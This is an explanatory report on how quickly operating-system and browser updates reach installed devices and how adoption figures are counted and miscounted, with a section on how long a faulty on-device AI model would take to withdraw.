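# How fast operating-system and browser updates reach installed devices, and how fast an on-device AI model could be withdrawn

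## How an update gets from its maker to a device

A software update is a new version of a program that its maker distributes to devices people already own. Operating systems such as Windows, Android and Apple's iOS, and web browsers such as Google's Chrome, receive updates for years after a device is sold. Some updates add functions, and many fix errors or close security holes. The maker prepares each update once, but every device has to install its own copy. Some devices do so within hours, while others take months or never install it.

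When a maker finds a fault in software on a billion devices, the time it takes for most of them to get the fix depends on the steps between the maker and the device. It also depends, more than one might expect, on what share of devices counts as "most". Companies now put AI models on phones and computers too, and a faulty model raises the same problem.

### From the first build to the restart

The maker writes the fix, builds a new version and tests it. A small app can go through this quickly. *Staged releases allow you to bring new features to your users quickly* (Armitage, 2018) describes a typical week for an app with 100,000 users on the Google Play app store: a build and internal tests on Monday, a trial among employees on Tuesday, release to a tenth of the public on Wednesday and to everyone on Thursday. A browser takes longer. According to *Chrome Release Cycle*, by Chromium, the open-source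 project on which Google builds Chrome, a new version spent four weeks in public testing before its general release, although security fixes went out every week in between. In September 2026, Google changed this routine and began to release a new version every two weeks instead of every four. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives security as one reason. AI tools now find more bugs, so there are more fixes to ship, and each fix appears in Chromium's public code before users have it, which gives attackers time to study it.

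Writing the fix is rarely the slow part. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the race between patches and attacks using earlier measurements, in which 78% of security flaws already had a patch when they became public. In their model, installing patches faster greatly reduced the share of systems open to attack, while removing the development delay for the remaining flaws barely changed it.

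Once a version passes its tests, most large makers use a staged rollout, offering the update to a growing fraction of devices so that faults show up before every device has it. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the tradeoff in choosing the size of each stage. Starting with a small group limits the damage from a bad release but takes longer to expose defects, and no single schedule is likely to suit every product. An earlier revision of Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle*, from when Chrome had six-week releases, lists stages of 5%, 15%, 50% and 100% for Windows and Mac computers. On iPhones, the update followed a fixed timetable, reaching 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the fourth and everyone on the seventh.

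A rollout can also stall. On Google Play, the share of users receiving an update rises only when the developer raises it, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. If crash reports come in, the developer can halt the rollout, and then nobody else gets that version.

A device doesn't receive an update until it checks for one. Windows computers check Microsoft's servers at random intervals, according to the company's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools*. In Chromium's *scheduler.cc* (2022), part of the browser's source code, the updater's periodic tasks run again five hours after the last round. A computer that is switched off doesn't check, and the administrator of a company's network can lengthen the interval or turn the checks off. Chromium allows checks to be turned off only on computers that belong to a managed network; on other computers, the updater ignores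 the setting and checks at least every 77 hours.

The download comes next, and ordinary conditions can delay it. According to Microsoft's *Windows Update FAQ*, Windows holds back some updates on a metered connection, where the user pays by the amount of data, and lets users pause updates for a time. Android phones may wait until they are charging, have more battery or are idle. An iPhone without enough free space cannot download an update over the air, and Apple's *If you need more space for an update on your iPhone* advises owners to clear some space or install the update through a computer. Android had the same problem until version 8.0, which can write an update into place as it arrives without first storing the whole package.

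Updating also depends on how long a device is online. Guyer (2022), in *Achieve better patch compliance with Update Connectivity data*, reported Microsoft's finding that a Windows computer needs at least two unbroken hours of connection, and six hours in total, after a release to update reliably. Tom's Guide, in *Windows updates need up to 8 hours to reliably install, says Microsoft*, concluded that people should leave their computers on for longer. Many devices therefore update late because their owners switch them off, without ever having refused an update.

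Makers have done most to hide the installation step. Many Android phones hold two copies of the system, so the updater can write the new version into the idle copy while the owner keeps using the other. Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains that the updater then reads the new copy back to check it for errors and marks it as the one to start from next time. If the new copy fails to start, the phone returns to the old one. Apple adds a permission step. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how the device sends Apple's server its unique chip number and a list of fingerprints of the software, and the server signs the request only if Apple still permits that version. A device with no connection to Apple therefore cannot update, even from a copy on a nearby Mac.

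A Windows computer or an Android phone that has fully installed a new version keeps running the old one until it restarts. Browsers also have to be relaunched. Google lets Chrome users close the notice that recommends a relaunch and keep using the old version for as long as they like, unless an administrator has set a deadline. Because restarts annoy people, makers bundle them, which can delay updates by days. *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a scheme in which several kinds of update download in the background and then wait for the next monthly Windows update, so that one restart covers them all. An update that just misses one month's round can therefore sit on the disk for weeks unless the user intervenes.

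### The adoption curve

An adoption curve shows the combined effect of these delays. It plots the share of devices running a release or a later one against days since release. Devices on later releases count because they also have the fixes, and with a new Chrome every two weeks, many devices will skip a given version or soon move past it.

Three numbers summarize such a curve. The half-time is the number of days from release until 50% of the counted devices run the update or a newer version. The 90% time is the number of days until 90% do. The ceiling is the share that the curve approaches but does not pass, because some devices never update.

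Many updates reach half of the devices that need them but are never observed to reach 90%. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, tracked security updates for ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers between 2008 and 2012. By the end of the observations, 78% of the updates had reached half of the vulnerable computers, but only 37% had reached nine tenths. These figures reveal little about current levels, because they are old and most of the ten programs then still relied on users to approve updates. Some of the remaining updates might also have reached 90% a few years later, but a delay that long would be little better than never reaching 90% for a maker with an urgent fault to correct.

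Models that explain such shapes usually start by assuming that the number of devices still waiting falls exponentially, with the same fraction of them installing the update each day. A device that has waited a month is no more likely to update tomorrow than one that has waited a day. If the average wait is T days, half of the devices update within about 0.69 × T days. Researchers have used this model for two decades. Rescorla fitted it to the patching of a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that web servers use, and got a half-life of 6.3 days, according to Nappa and colleagues. Lohn and Jackson used a baseline average wait of 144 days, which means half of the devices in their model update within about 100 days.

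One exponential is too simple for a whole population, however. It always climbs to 100% in the end, and Lohn and Jackson themselves note that some systems may never be able to take a patch. It also gives the phone that updates overnight and the laptop whose owner dismisses every notice the same average wait. The remedy is to split the devices into groups and add up the results:

F(t) = Σ w × (1 − exp(−(t − d)/T))

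Here F(t) is the share of devices that have the update t days after release. Each group has a share w of all devices, a delay d before the maker offers it the update, and an average wait T after that. A group adds to F(t) only after t exceeds d. Devices that never update form a group that adds nothing, so the ceiling on F(t) is the sum of the other groups' shares.

The formula assumes that an update becomes available to a whole group on day d, but a staged rollout releases it gradually. It also assumes a steady rate of installation, but people do not always install updates that way. Rescorla saw one wave of patching when the OpenSSL flaw became public and another when a worm began to exploit it. The formula is better for showing which delay matters at each point on the curve than for predicting the exact day.

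### An invented example

In this made-up example, 60% of devices update automatically, after a 14-day delay for the staged rollout and an average wait of 5 more days. Another 25% are updated by hand. The new version is available to them from the first day (d = 0), but their users take 60 days on average to install it. The remaining 15% never update.

| Days since release | Automatic, % of all devices | By hand, % of all devices | Total, % |
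|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 7.1 | 49.0 |
| 30 | 57.6 | 9.8 | 67.4 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| 97 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| 365 | 60.0 | 24.9 | 84.9 |

The half-time is about 20 days. The curve reaches 80% at about day 97 and never reaches 90%, because its ceiling is 85%. A maker who promises a fix on "most devices" could therefore mean three weeks, three months or never, depending on what share of devices counts as "most".

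Different measures also speed up different parts of the curve. If the maker offers the fix to everybody at once instead of in stages, the half-time falls from 20 days to about 8, but the 80% mark stays at day 97 because the automatic group has finished updating by then. If the maker instead persuades people who update by hand to act twice as fast, the half-time only falls to 19 days, but the 80% mark moves up to day 49. Neither measure raises the ceiling. Only a change among the 15% could do that, and those devices may be too old, too short of storage or too seldom online to receive any update.

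### On-device models and rollback

An on-device model is an AI model that is stored and run on the user's own phone or computer. Most of it is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a program on the device loads to produce answers. If a model runs as an online service, the company can replace a faulty version on its own servers, and every user's next request goes to the replacement. With an on-device model, each device has its own copy that the company must replace.

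In a rollback, a maker withdraws a faulty release by disabling it, deleting it or replacing it with an earlier or corrected one. The rollback normally reaches devices as another update.

Part of the reason is that stopping a release does not undo it. When a developer halts a rollout on Google Play, people who already have the new version keep it; Armitage writes that they "will not downgrade". Android orders an app's releases by a number called the version code, and treats the higher number as newer. To bring back the old version, a developer therefore has to rebuild it under a higher number than the faulty one and release it again, in stages, to the same users.

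Security is the other part. Old versions have holes that attackers know about and could use if they could return a phone to last year's system. Apple designs its update system to prevent this. Once Apple stops signing an old version of iOS, its server will refuse any request to install that version. Apple could presumably keep signing an old version, but each device would still have to contact the server and go through an installation.

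An Android phone that keeps a spare copy of the system can return to it without any new release. The phone switches back automatically when the new version fails to start or fails its integrity checks. A model that gives dangerous advice would not trigger this, because giving bad advice causes neither failure.

A rollback therefore goes through the same steps as the update it reverses, and it has its own adoption curve, where day 0 is the day the maker releases the correction. Makers have some shorter routes, such as turning off a feature through a setting that the device fetches from a server, or replacing a single component, but these also work only on devices that connect to the maker's servers.

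How long the rollback takes depends on which devices have the faulty model. In the invented example, suppose that the release introduced the bad model, and that the maker stops the release on day 30 and issues a correction. By then 67% of devices have the model, and about 85% of those belong to the automatic group. If both groups update as they did before, the correction reaches half of the affected devices in about 18 days and 90% of them in about 34. The same update would never reach 90% of all devices, but the slowest devices don't need it because they never received the bad model. If the model was instead installed at the factory, the 15% of devices that never update also have it and will keep it.

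## What adoption figures count, and where they mislead

In the invented example, the version on every device was known, but nobody has a complete list for real phones and computers. Published adoption figures come from partial counts, and two counts of the same release in the same month can differ widely. In January 2026, Apple's newest iPhone system was on about 15% of iPhones by one widely quoted count and 55% by another.

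### Four ways of counting

The makers have the most direct information, because devices contact their servers. Apple publishes version shares for "devices that transacted on the App Store" on a single day. It does not explain what "transacted" means, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Updates Its Own iOS Version Figures* pointed out, and news sites have interpreted it differently. heise's *Apple provides initial figures for iOS 26* took it to mean devices that had visited the store, while AppleInsider wrote of devices that had completed a transaction. The figure covers nearly every iPhone in daily use if automatic app updates count, but fewer phones, probably with more active owners, if only downloads the owner requests count.

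Google's device figures for developers cover devices on Google Play that were active during a seven-day period. A tablet that goes online on one random day a month has about a 23% chance of appearing in a seven-day count, compared with about 3% for a one-day count. It is also likely to update late, because updates need hours of connection. A short counting period therefore leaves out many of the slowest devices and makes adoption look faster than it is.

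Web-traffic counts don't depend on the maker. Statcounter, an analytics company, supplies websites with code that records each page view. Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts its reach at more than a million sites. Because the company counts page views rather than visitors, a browser that loads 500 pages counts 500 times as much as one that loads a single page. Statcounter reasonably defends this as the right way to measure internet usage, but it is a poor way to measure how far a fix has spread, because a phone that loads one page a day also needs the fix.

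Statcounter doesn't weight its data by country. In July 2022 it recorded 432 million page views from Turkey and 213 million from China, so Turkey had about twice China's weight in the world figures.

A web count has to infer the operating-system version from the user agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to every website to identify itself. Browser makers decide what the string contains. Microsoft Edge, for example, reports "Windows NT 10.0" on both Windows 10 and Windows 11, which is one reason to be careful with competing estimates of Windows 10's share.

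Code inside apps can read the operating system's version directly. TelemetryDeck, a German company, supplies such code to app developers and publishes the combined results. Its *Orbital Survey* (2026) draws on more than 10,000 apps with over 10 million monthly users, and the company acknowledges that the sample is biased. Most of the apps are American or European, and many come from small, independent developers, whose users tend to be more technically minded. The survey's iOS figures also include iPads, which lag behind iPhones. In February 2026, Apple found the latest system on 66% of all iPhones but only 57% of all iPads.

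Companies track their own computers with management software that reports the version on each machine. These inventories can include computers that never open a web page or an app store. But they contain no home computers, and a company's administrator may hold an update back for months, so the adoption figures reflect the policies of IT departments more than the habits of individual users. The figures also depend on how soon administrators delete machines that have stopped reporting.

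### How Statcounter miscounted iOS 26

Apple released iOS 26, the successor to iOS 18, in September 2025. On January 8, 2026, the news site Cult of Mac reported from Statcounter data that only about 15% of iPhone users had installed it. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Shows Unusually Slow Adoption Months After Release* (2026) listed 10.6% on iOS 26.1, 4.6% on iOS 26.2 and 1.1% on the original release, with more than 60% still on iOS 18. A year earlier, Statcounter had found iOS 18 on about 63% of iPhones. Commentators blamed the slow adoption on Liquid Glass, iOS 26's translucent redesign, which many users disliked.

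MacRumors also checked its own visitors and found that 89.3% had used iOS 18 in the first week of January 2025, but only 25.7% appeared to use iOS 26 in the same week of 2026. These figures did not independently confirm the other count, because both counts relied on the user agent string, which Apple had changed.

When iOS 26 came out, WebKit, the project that develops Safari's browser engine, announced that Safari on the new system no longer states the current system version. On an iPhone with iOS 26.0, Safari gives the system as iOS 18.6 and its own version as 26.0. The Apple engineer Fulgham (2025) explained in *Revise frozen Safari UA iOS version to 18_6_2* that many websites broke because their code could not recognize that 26 is higher than 18. Apple made the change permanent because it also makes it harder to track a device by its combination of technical details ("fingerprinting").

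Statcounter therefore counted Safari visits from iPhones on iOS 26 as visits from iOS 18. Pixel Envy's *Updating the Record on iOS 26 Usage Share* compared the strings that different browsers sent from one iPhone and found that Chrome still gave the true system version, while Safari did not. So the 15% was roughly the share of page views that came from iOS 26 through non-Safari browsers, which most iPhone owners don't use.

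On an iPhone, Safari's version number rises with the system's. A program could therefore have worked out the correct system version from the Safari version in the browser's user-agent string, but Statcounter's program read the system field instead.

A comparison with other sources could have revealed the problem sooner. In January 2025, TelemetryDeck reported about 78% on iOS 18, some 15 points above Statcounter. A year later the gap was 40 points. If users had rejected the redesign, both counts should have fallen.

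Statcounter's chief executive confirmed the error, according to Pixel Envy's *Two Small iOS 26 Usage Share Updates*, and the company began correcting its method on January 19. The first full day of corrected data put iOS 26's share at 49%. Later that week it was 52.6%, close to TelemetryDeck's 54.8%, according to Cult of Mac's *iOS 26 adoption rate isn’t as lousy as suspected*. Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, had already recorded a share of about 50% among its Safari visitors on January 11.

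Statcounter did not correct its earlier figures, although it allows itself 45 days to revise published data and could have corrected those from early December onward. heise's *iOS 26 Usage* noted that the company had left the incorrect figures online with a warning. A chart drawn from these data would show iOS 26 stuck at a low level for four months and then jumping. A half-time calculated from it would reflect when Statcounter fixed the error rather than when devices updated.

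Apple then published its own count, dated February 12, with iOS 26 on 74% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years and 66% of all iPhones. The table compares the competing figures, with days counted from the release on September 15, 2025.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Days since release | What it counts | Share on iOS 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statcounter, before the correction | January 8 | 115 | Page views | about 15% |
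| Wikimedia | January 11 | 118 | Safari visitors | about 50% |
| Statcounter, corrected | Week of January 19 | 126–132 | Page views | 52.6% |
| TelemetryDeck | Week of January 19 | 126–132 | Users of certain apps | 54.8% |
| Apple, all iPhones | February 12 | 150 | iPhones that "transacted" | 66% |
| Apple, recent iPhones | February 12 | 150 | The same, models up to four years old | 74% |

The remaining figures can all be correct and still differ. Apple's count came at least 18 days after the two just above it in the table, and more iPhones had updated by then. Apple's own two figures differ only because they cover different sets of phones, and older models update less.

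The corrected counts still showed a real slowdown. Wikimedia's share was about 20 points lower than in the same week of the previous year, and TelemetryDeck's fell by a similar amount. Pixel Envy first suggested that users might be hesitating, but in light of Apple's figures called it more likely that Apple had started pushing the update later than usual. The counts can't show which explanation is right, because they record only which version a device runs, not the reason it runs that version.

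### A poll of Android enthusiasts

A count can also mislead when every version is recorded correctly, if it covers the wrong people. In October 2026, Android 17 was on just 1% of active devices by Google's count (Sharma, 2026, *Android 17 is barely making a dent*). Android Authority, the website that reported this figure, then asked its readers which version their phones ran. In the results published on November 25, 506 of 870 votes, or 58.2%, were for Android 17 (Walker, 2026, *Survey says nearly 3 in 5 readers are already on Android 17*).

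The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the voters had been a random sample of Android owners, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points, and a true share of 1% would have meant only about nine voters with Android 17.

The voters were readers of an Android site who chose to answer. Walker acknowledges that most readers are enthusiasts and more likely to run the newest software. The poll also ran for several weeks after Google's count, which gave more phones time to update.

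The selection in this poll must have been strong. Excluding 25 voters who had no Android phone or were unsure, 506 reported having Android 17 and 339 an older version, while the ratio in Google's count was 1 to 99. If Google's figure still held in late November, owners of phones with Android 17 were almost 150 times as likely to vote as other Android owners. Even if the true share had risen to 10% by then, they were about 13 times as likely.

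The result is weak evidence for Walker's suggestion that manufacturers' rollouts are going well, because a poll of enthusiasts could give a high share even if most manufacturers had released nothing. More votes would only have given a more precise estimate of what this site's voters use.

MacRumors' visitors show the same effect in a milder form. In January 2025, 89.3% of them used iOS 18, compared with 68% of all iPhones by Apple's count. Such figures can still show changes from year to year, as long as the same sort of people keep visiting and the site reads their software versions correctly.

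### One version, or that version and later

News reports often give the share of devices on a single version. That share doesn't show how far a fix has spread, so an adoption curve also counts devices on later versions.

The share of devices on one version can fall while the share on that version or later rises. At the end of October 2026, TelemetryDeck's *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* showed 55.0% of devices on iOS 26 and 36.4% on its successor, iOS 27. By December 3, iOS 26 had fallen to 32.3% and iOS 27 had risen to 60.7%, according to Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*. The share on iOS 26 or later therefore grew from 91% to 93%, but the iOS 26 figures alone could suggest that a fix included in the first release of iOS 26 had disappeared from more than a fifth of devices within about a month.

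Point releases widen the gap between the share of devices on an exact version and the share that have its fixes. After Statcounter's correction, 6.2% of iPhones were on iOS 26.1 and 45.5% were on iOS 26.2. A fix that came with iOS 26.1 had therefore reached about 52% of iPhones, over eight times the share on iOS 26.1 itself.

Google publishes only cumulative Android shares, and journalists subtract one from another to get the share of each version. In the October count, 56.4% of devices ran Android 14 or newer, while 15.3% ran exactly Android 14. Adding up the separate shares can give too low a total if the list leaves out some versions. Sharma's shares for Android 11, 12 and 13 add up to 32%, but 43.6% of devices ran Android 13 or older. The difference is the share of devices running versions older than Android 11.

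Analysts can also use a cumulative share to check their count. Phones rarely return to an older version, so the share on a given version or later should almost never fall. If it does, the most likely cause is a change in which devices the analysts counted or how they identified their versions.

The share of iPhones on the newest major version can understate how many have a security fix. Apple kept issuing security updates for iOS 18 after it released iOS 26, so some iPhones could get a fix without moving to iOS 26. The count should include every version that contains the fix.

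### Phones in drawers and computers offline

All of these methods, apart from some inventories, count active devices. They leave out phones and laptops that have gone unused for months, and machines that run every day without an internet connection. Google's count also leaves out Android phones without Google Play, which include most phones sold in China, so its 1% figure for Android 17 doesn't show how quickly those phones update.

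Leaving out inactive devices can inflate the adoption figure. Suppose a program is installed on 1,000 laptops. In one week, 800 of them contact its maker, and 720 of those have the latest update. The maker can truthfully report 90% adoption among active devices, although only 72% of the installed base has the update.

Suppose 150 of the other 200 laptops are in drawers and 50 are in use but offline. The 150 cause no trouble until someone switches them on and starts using the old software. With the 50 included, 720 of the 850 laptops in use have the update, or 85%. For an ordinary security hole this may be tolerable, because an attacker cannot reach an offline laptop over the internet. But a faulty on-device AI model needs no connection to produce its answers, so those 50 laptops would keep using it, and the maker's figure of 90% does not include them.

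### Reading a figure

An adoption percentage is of little use unless readers know which devices it counts, on what date and how many days after release. The 1% figure for Android 17 covers devices that contacted Google Play within a seven-day period. The news reports appeared at the end of October, but the data were from October 19 (Kurfürst, 2026, *Android 17 běží jen na 1 % mobilů*). Google had released Android 17 on June 16 (Karásek, 2026, *Žhavte svoje Pixely! Google právě uvolnil finální Android 17*), so the count came 125 days after release.

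Adoption figures also depend on which release date they count from. Google offered Android 17 to its own Pixel phones first, on June 16, and other manufacturers send out new versions on their own schedules. Counting from the day a phone's manufacturer offers the update shows how quickly owners install it. A count from June 16 also includes the manufacturer's delay, so it is the right figure for how long a fix from Google takes to reach people.

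Comparing two releases requires the same three pieces of information for each. AppleInsider compared Apple's figures for iOS 26 with those for iOS 18 from January 2025 as if both releases were at the same stage of the rollout. Among recent iPhones, the shares were 74% for iOS 26 and 76% for iOS 18. But Miller (2026), in *Are people updating to iOS 26?*, calculated that iOS 26 had been available for 150 days at the time of Apple's count, and iOS 18 for only 127.

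Later data allow a rough adjustment. By early June, iOS 26 had reached 86% of recent iPhones, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall* (2026). Its share rose about 0.1 points a day after February, and probably faster before then. Subtracting 23 days of growth at that rate gives at most about 72% for iOS 26 on day 127, at least four points behind iOS 18.

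## Silent updates: Chrome, Edge and Firefox

Browsers update much faster than phones. iOS 26 took about five months to reach 66% of iPhones by Apple's count, while in 2012 a new version of Chrome reached 85% of Chrome users in a week. Since Google launched Chrome in 2008, it has relied on silent updates, which download and install without asking the user. Not having to ask probably does speed up installation, and it is the usual explanation for Chrome's speed. But a silent update also needs a restart, and a user who doesn't know about the update has no reason to restart.

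### How a browser replaces itself

On a desktop computer, a separate program updates Chrome. It checks Google's servers for a newer version every few hours, even when the browser is closed. To stage the rollout, the servers offer a new version only with a certain probability, which Google sets for each release, as Duebendorfer and Frei described in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). Two identical computers that check at the same moment may get different results. A computer that is offered the new version downloads the files, and Chrome uses them the next time it starts.

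Meanwhile, the open browser keeps running the old version, because it loaded its code from disk into memory when it started and new files on the disk don't affect that copy. Someone who leaves Chrome open for three weeks runs code that is at least three weeks old, even if the updater installed a new version on the first day. In 2009, Chrome didn't notify users that an update was waiting. It now shows a message in the top right corner of the window.

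Closing the browser's last window doesn't always complete an update, because Mac applications typically keep running without one. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Chrome 150 on the Mac restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open, since the user has no open pages to lose. As of July 2026, Google was also developing dynamic patching, which would replace Chrome's separate processes, such as those for web pages and graphics, one after another while the browser stays open. Google expects this to make a full restart unnecessary in most cases. Chrome can already replace some parts, such as its on-device AI model, and turn features on or off without a new version of the browser.

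On phones, the app stores deliver the update. Chromium's older release plan had four stages on Windows and Mac computers, starting at 5% of users. It was more cautious on Android, starting at 1% and going through 5%, 10% and 50% before reaching everyone. Linux computers got the new version all at once.

### Measurements from 2009 to 2012

Duebendorfer worked at Google and Frei at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. They took user agent strings from the logs of Google's web servers and used a cookie to count each browser only once a day. For 21 days after each release, they calculated what share of the day's users were running it. They compared only users of the same major version, so people who still had Firefox 2, for example, did not lower the figure for an update to Firefox 3.

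The table shows the best result for each browser and a later Safari release that did worse. All the updates took effect only when the browser next started.

| Browser version | Automatic checks | What the user had to do | Share after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 1.0.154.48 | Every five hours | Nothing | 97% |
| Firefox 3.0.8 | Apparently at least daily | Accept with one click | 85% |
| Safari 3.1.1 | Daily at most | Accept in Apple's system updater | 53% |
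| Safari 3.2.1 | Daily at most | The same, on a recently updated Mac system | 33% |
| Opera 9.63 | Weekly | Reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions | 24% |

The shares fall as updating requires more work from the user. The comparison leaves out Internet Explorer. According to InternetNews' *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (2009), Internet Explorer sent websites only its major version number, so the logs could not show whether it had the latest fixes.

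Later counts of browsers in use also found that Chrome updated quickly. The Next Web's *Latest version of Google Chrome surpasses 85% adoption one week after launch* (2012) reported figures from the advertising company Chitika. Chrome 22 was on 22% of Chrome browsers within a day and 85% within a week, while Chrome 21 had taken ten days to reach 85%. If 22% of the remaining users had updated each day, 82% would have had the new version after seven days, close to the 85% observed.

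Chrome looks much slower in the data of Nappa and colleagues, who found a median half-time of 15 days and a median 90% time of 246 days. Reaching 95% took 447 days. Both results can be correct, because Google's logs contained only browsers used that day, while Nappa and colleagues used reports from antivirus software, which also cover rarely opened copies. The gap would be wider if the studies had defined an update in the same way. Duebendorfer and Frei recorded which version was running, so their figures include the wait for a restart, whereas Nappa and colleagues counted a computer as updated once the new files were installed.

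The long tail also means that the simple exponential model can be unreliable. Under that model, a half-time of 15 days would give a 90% time of about 50 days. One Chrome update in the study took 52 days, but another took about four times as long.

*Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (2010) examined how users abandon old browser versions. Of 309 version histories, 44 were clean enough to analyze, and the declines in those lasted between 60 and 600 days. The times users waited before abandoning a version were heavy-tailed, meaning very long waits were much more common than an exponential model predicts. With this distribution, a browser that has been out of date for months is less likely to update tomorrow than one that fell behind yesterday.

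Nappa and colleagues attribute their slower result mainly to inactive programs. That explanation fits a computer left switched off better than an unused copy of Chrome on a computer used every day, because Chrome's updater works while the browser is closed. Some of the slow copies probably had a blocked or broken updater.

### Does silence cause the speed?

The 2009 ranking is not enough to settle this, because the browsers differed in more than whether they prompted the user. Chrome checked for updates far more often than Opera. Safari's share fell by 20 percentage points between two releases with the same update procedure, because Apple began to require a newer version of the Mac operating system. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) cites earlier work in which download size and the user's experience both had a large effect on the delay.

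The users differed as well. Chrome had left beta testing only in December 2008, so its users in early 2009 had all recently chosen to install a new browser and may have been unusually willing to restart it. The type of user can affect update speed considerably. Nappa and colleagues found a half-time for Firefox of 36 days among all users but 13 days among security analysts, whom they identified by the specialist software on their computers.

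The 2009 results suggest that silent updates did more to increase the share of users who eventually updated than to speed up the first few days. Firefox was ahead of Chrome for the first five days. It asked the user to accept the update and then restarted immediately, while Chrome installed the new version and waited for the next restart without requesting one. An intrusive message evidently gets willing users to act quickly. But Firefox then leveled off at 85%, while Chrome reached 97%, presumably because it also updated people who would have dismissed a message.

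People dismiss such messages for reasons that don't go away if they wait another week. *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) summarizes interviews with 37 Windows users, who avoided updates because they brought unwanted features, because the benefit was hard to judge, or because the program already worked.

A better test compares the same program before and after it switched to silent updates. Nappa and colleagues did this for three programs, separating the versions that updated silently from those that needed the user's approval.

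| Program | Half-time with manual updates | Half-time with silent updates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 26 days | 20 days | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 97 days | 62 days | 36% |
| Adobe Flash Player | 158 days | 107 days | 32% |

All three became faster, but by much less than the comparison between browsers would suggest. In the same study, Chrome's half-time was 58% shorter than Firefox's overall. Some of that gap must come from other differences, such as who used each browser and how often it checked for updates.

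The comparison within programs may also reflect changes over time, since the silent versions all came later, when users may have had faster connections or more fear of attacks. Firefox got silent updates only in August 2012 and the data end that year, so they cover just a few months of silent updating. Both Firefox half-times in the table are also below the 36 days for Firefox overall, which could not happen if the two groups were a simple split of the whole. These problems make the size of the effect less trustworthy than its direction, which is the same in all three programs.

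How easily users can refuse an update may matter more than whether the browser asks them first. By 2011, Firefox had automatic updates and a new version every six weeks, like Chrome. Pingdom's *Comparing the efficiency of Chrome’s and Firefox’s automated updates (study)* used Statcounter data to measure what share of each browser's users a new version reached. Every Chrome version reached about 90%. Firefox 6 peaked at 88.3% and Firefox 7 at 83.6%, even with everyone on Firefox 4 or older excluded. Some readers told Pingdom that they had turned updates off because new versions broke their add-ons. Asa Dotzler of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, replied that users could simply say no to an update, and that Google made this much more difficult.

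Users who turn updates off miss every later version, so if a browser allows this, each release can reach slightly fewer users than the last. This would explain why Chrome's peaks stayed level while Firefox's fell, but two Firefox versions are too few to show that this is the cause.

### The two-week cycle

A finished change also has to wait for a release. Google released new Chrome versions every six weeks from 2010 and every four weeks from 2021, according to *Google puts Chrome updates on the fast track with its newest release* (Keverenge, 2026). Google switched to a two-week cycle with Chrome 153 on September 8, 2026.

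Edge was slightly earlier. Microsoft's *Faster updates, enterprise-friendly schedule* (2026) set August 27 as the date for Edge 152, the first version on its two-week cycle, and said each release would contain about half as much new material as before. Sneddon's *Firefox is getting updates twice as fast from September* (2026) reported that Mozilla also planned to move from monthly releases to one every two weeks in September. Mozilla did so with Firefox 155, according to Goodtech's *Firefox 155* (2026). Mozilla's Sylvestre Ledru called the faster schedule an "experiment" for now, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule, just like Chrome and Edge*.

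Chrome's move from a four-week to a two-week release cycle cuts the average wait between finishing a change and releasing it by about a third, from about 43 days to 29. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) compares the old and new timetables. Under the old one, developers would have split off the code for Chrome 154 on September 21 and released it on October 20, after 29 days of testing and correction. The new timetable allows 22 days. A change that is ready at a random moment also waits half a cycle, on average, for the next version to split off, which is 14 days under the old timetable and 7 under the new one.

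Urgent security fixes don't wait that long, because Google copies them into the version users already have. Before Chrome 77, fixes took 35 days on average to get from Chrome's public code to a release, according to TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure*. Google then moved to security releases every two weeks and, in 2023, every week. The new cycle makes little difference to serious fixes that would have gone into a weekly release anyway, but it does more to speed up the less serious ones that Google leaves for the next full version.

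Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. In July 2026 it was testing a schedule of two security releases a week.

Silent updates don't make users restart their browsers. Google says it takes one to two days to assess and fix a serious security bug, then test and release the fix. It also says that waiting for a restart can add significantly to the risk of attack, but doesn't say how long that wait is.

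If someone restarts the browser every 14 days, an update that arrives at a random point in that period waits an average of 7 days to be applied. With weekly releases, a finished fix also waits an average of 3.5 days to be released, for a total of 10.5 days. Releasing twice a week cuts the total to 8.75 days, a reduction of a sixth. For someone who restarts every day, the same change cuts the total from 4 days to 2.25. Faster releases therefore help proportionally more on browsers that were already more up to date.

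The shorter cycle also makes adoption look worse than it is. Suppose that every week, half of the browsers still waiting for a release start running it. If new versions come every four weeks, 94% of browsers are on the newest version just before the next one appears. If they come every two weeks, only 75% are on the newest, 19% are on the version before it, and about 5% are one version further back. Browsers update equally fast in both cases, and 94% have a fix four weeks after its release. Anyone who compares the peak share of Chrome 154 with that of a version from 2025 could easily mistake the effect of the shorter cycle for slower updating.

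Other parts of the schedule also increase the number of versions in use at once. Google gives each new version to some users about two weeks before its general release. Under the new timetable, the early release of Chrome 154 was due the day after the general release of 153 began. Each weekly security release adds another build number within a version.

The staged rollout also takes time. When Google released a build of Chrome 155 with 37 security fixes in the autumn of 2026, it said the build would reach users "over the coming days/weeks". Version 156 was already in beta testing. If a rollout takes two weeks, it ends as the next version's rollout begins.

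It is uncertain whether Chrome still reaches 85% of its users in a week. Neither Google's July post on security nor Mason and Ravichandran's two posts on the new cycle give adoption figures. When Google released Chrome 152, which had 327 security fixes, it said it may withhold the details of a bug "until a majority of users are updated with a fix" (Google, 2026). This gives less protection to the slower half of users, who may still have the flaw when the details come out.

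### Who is left behind

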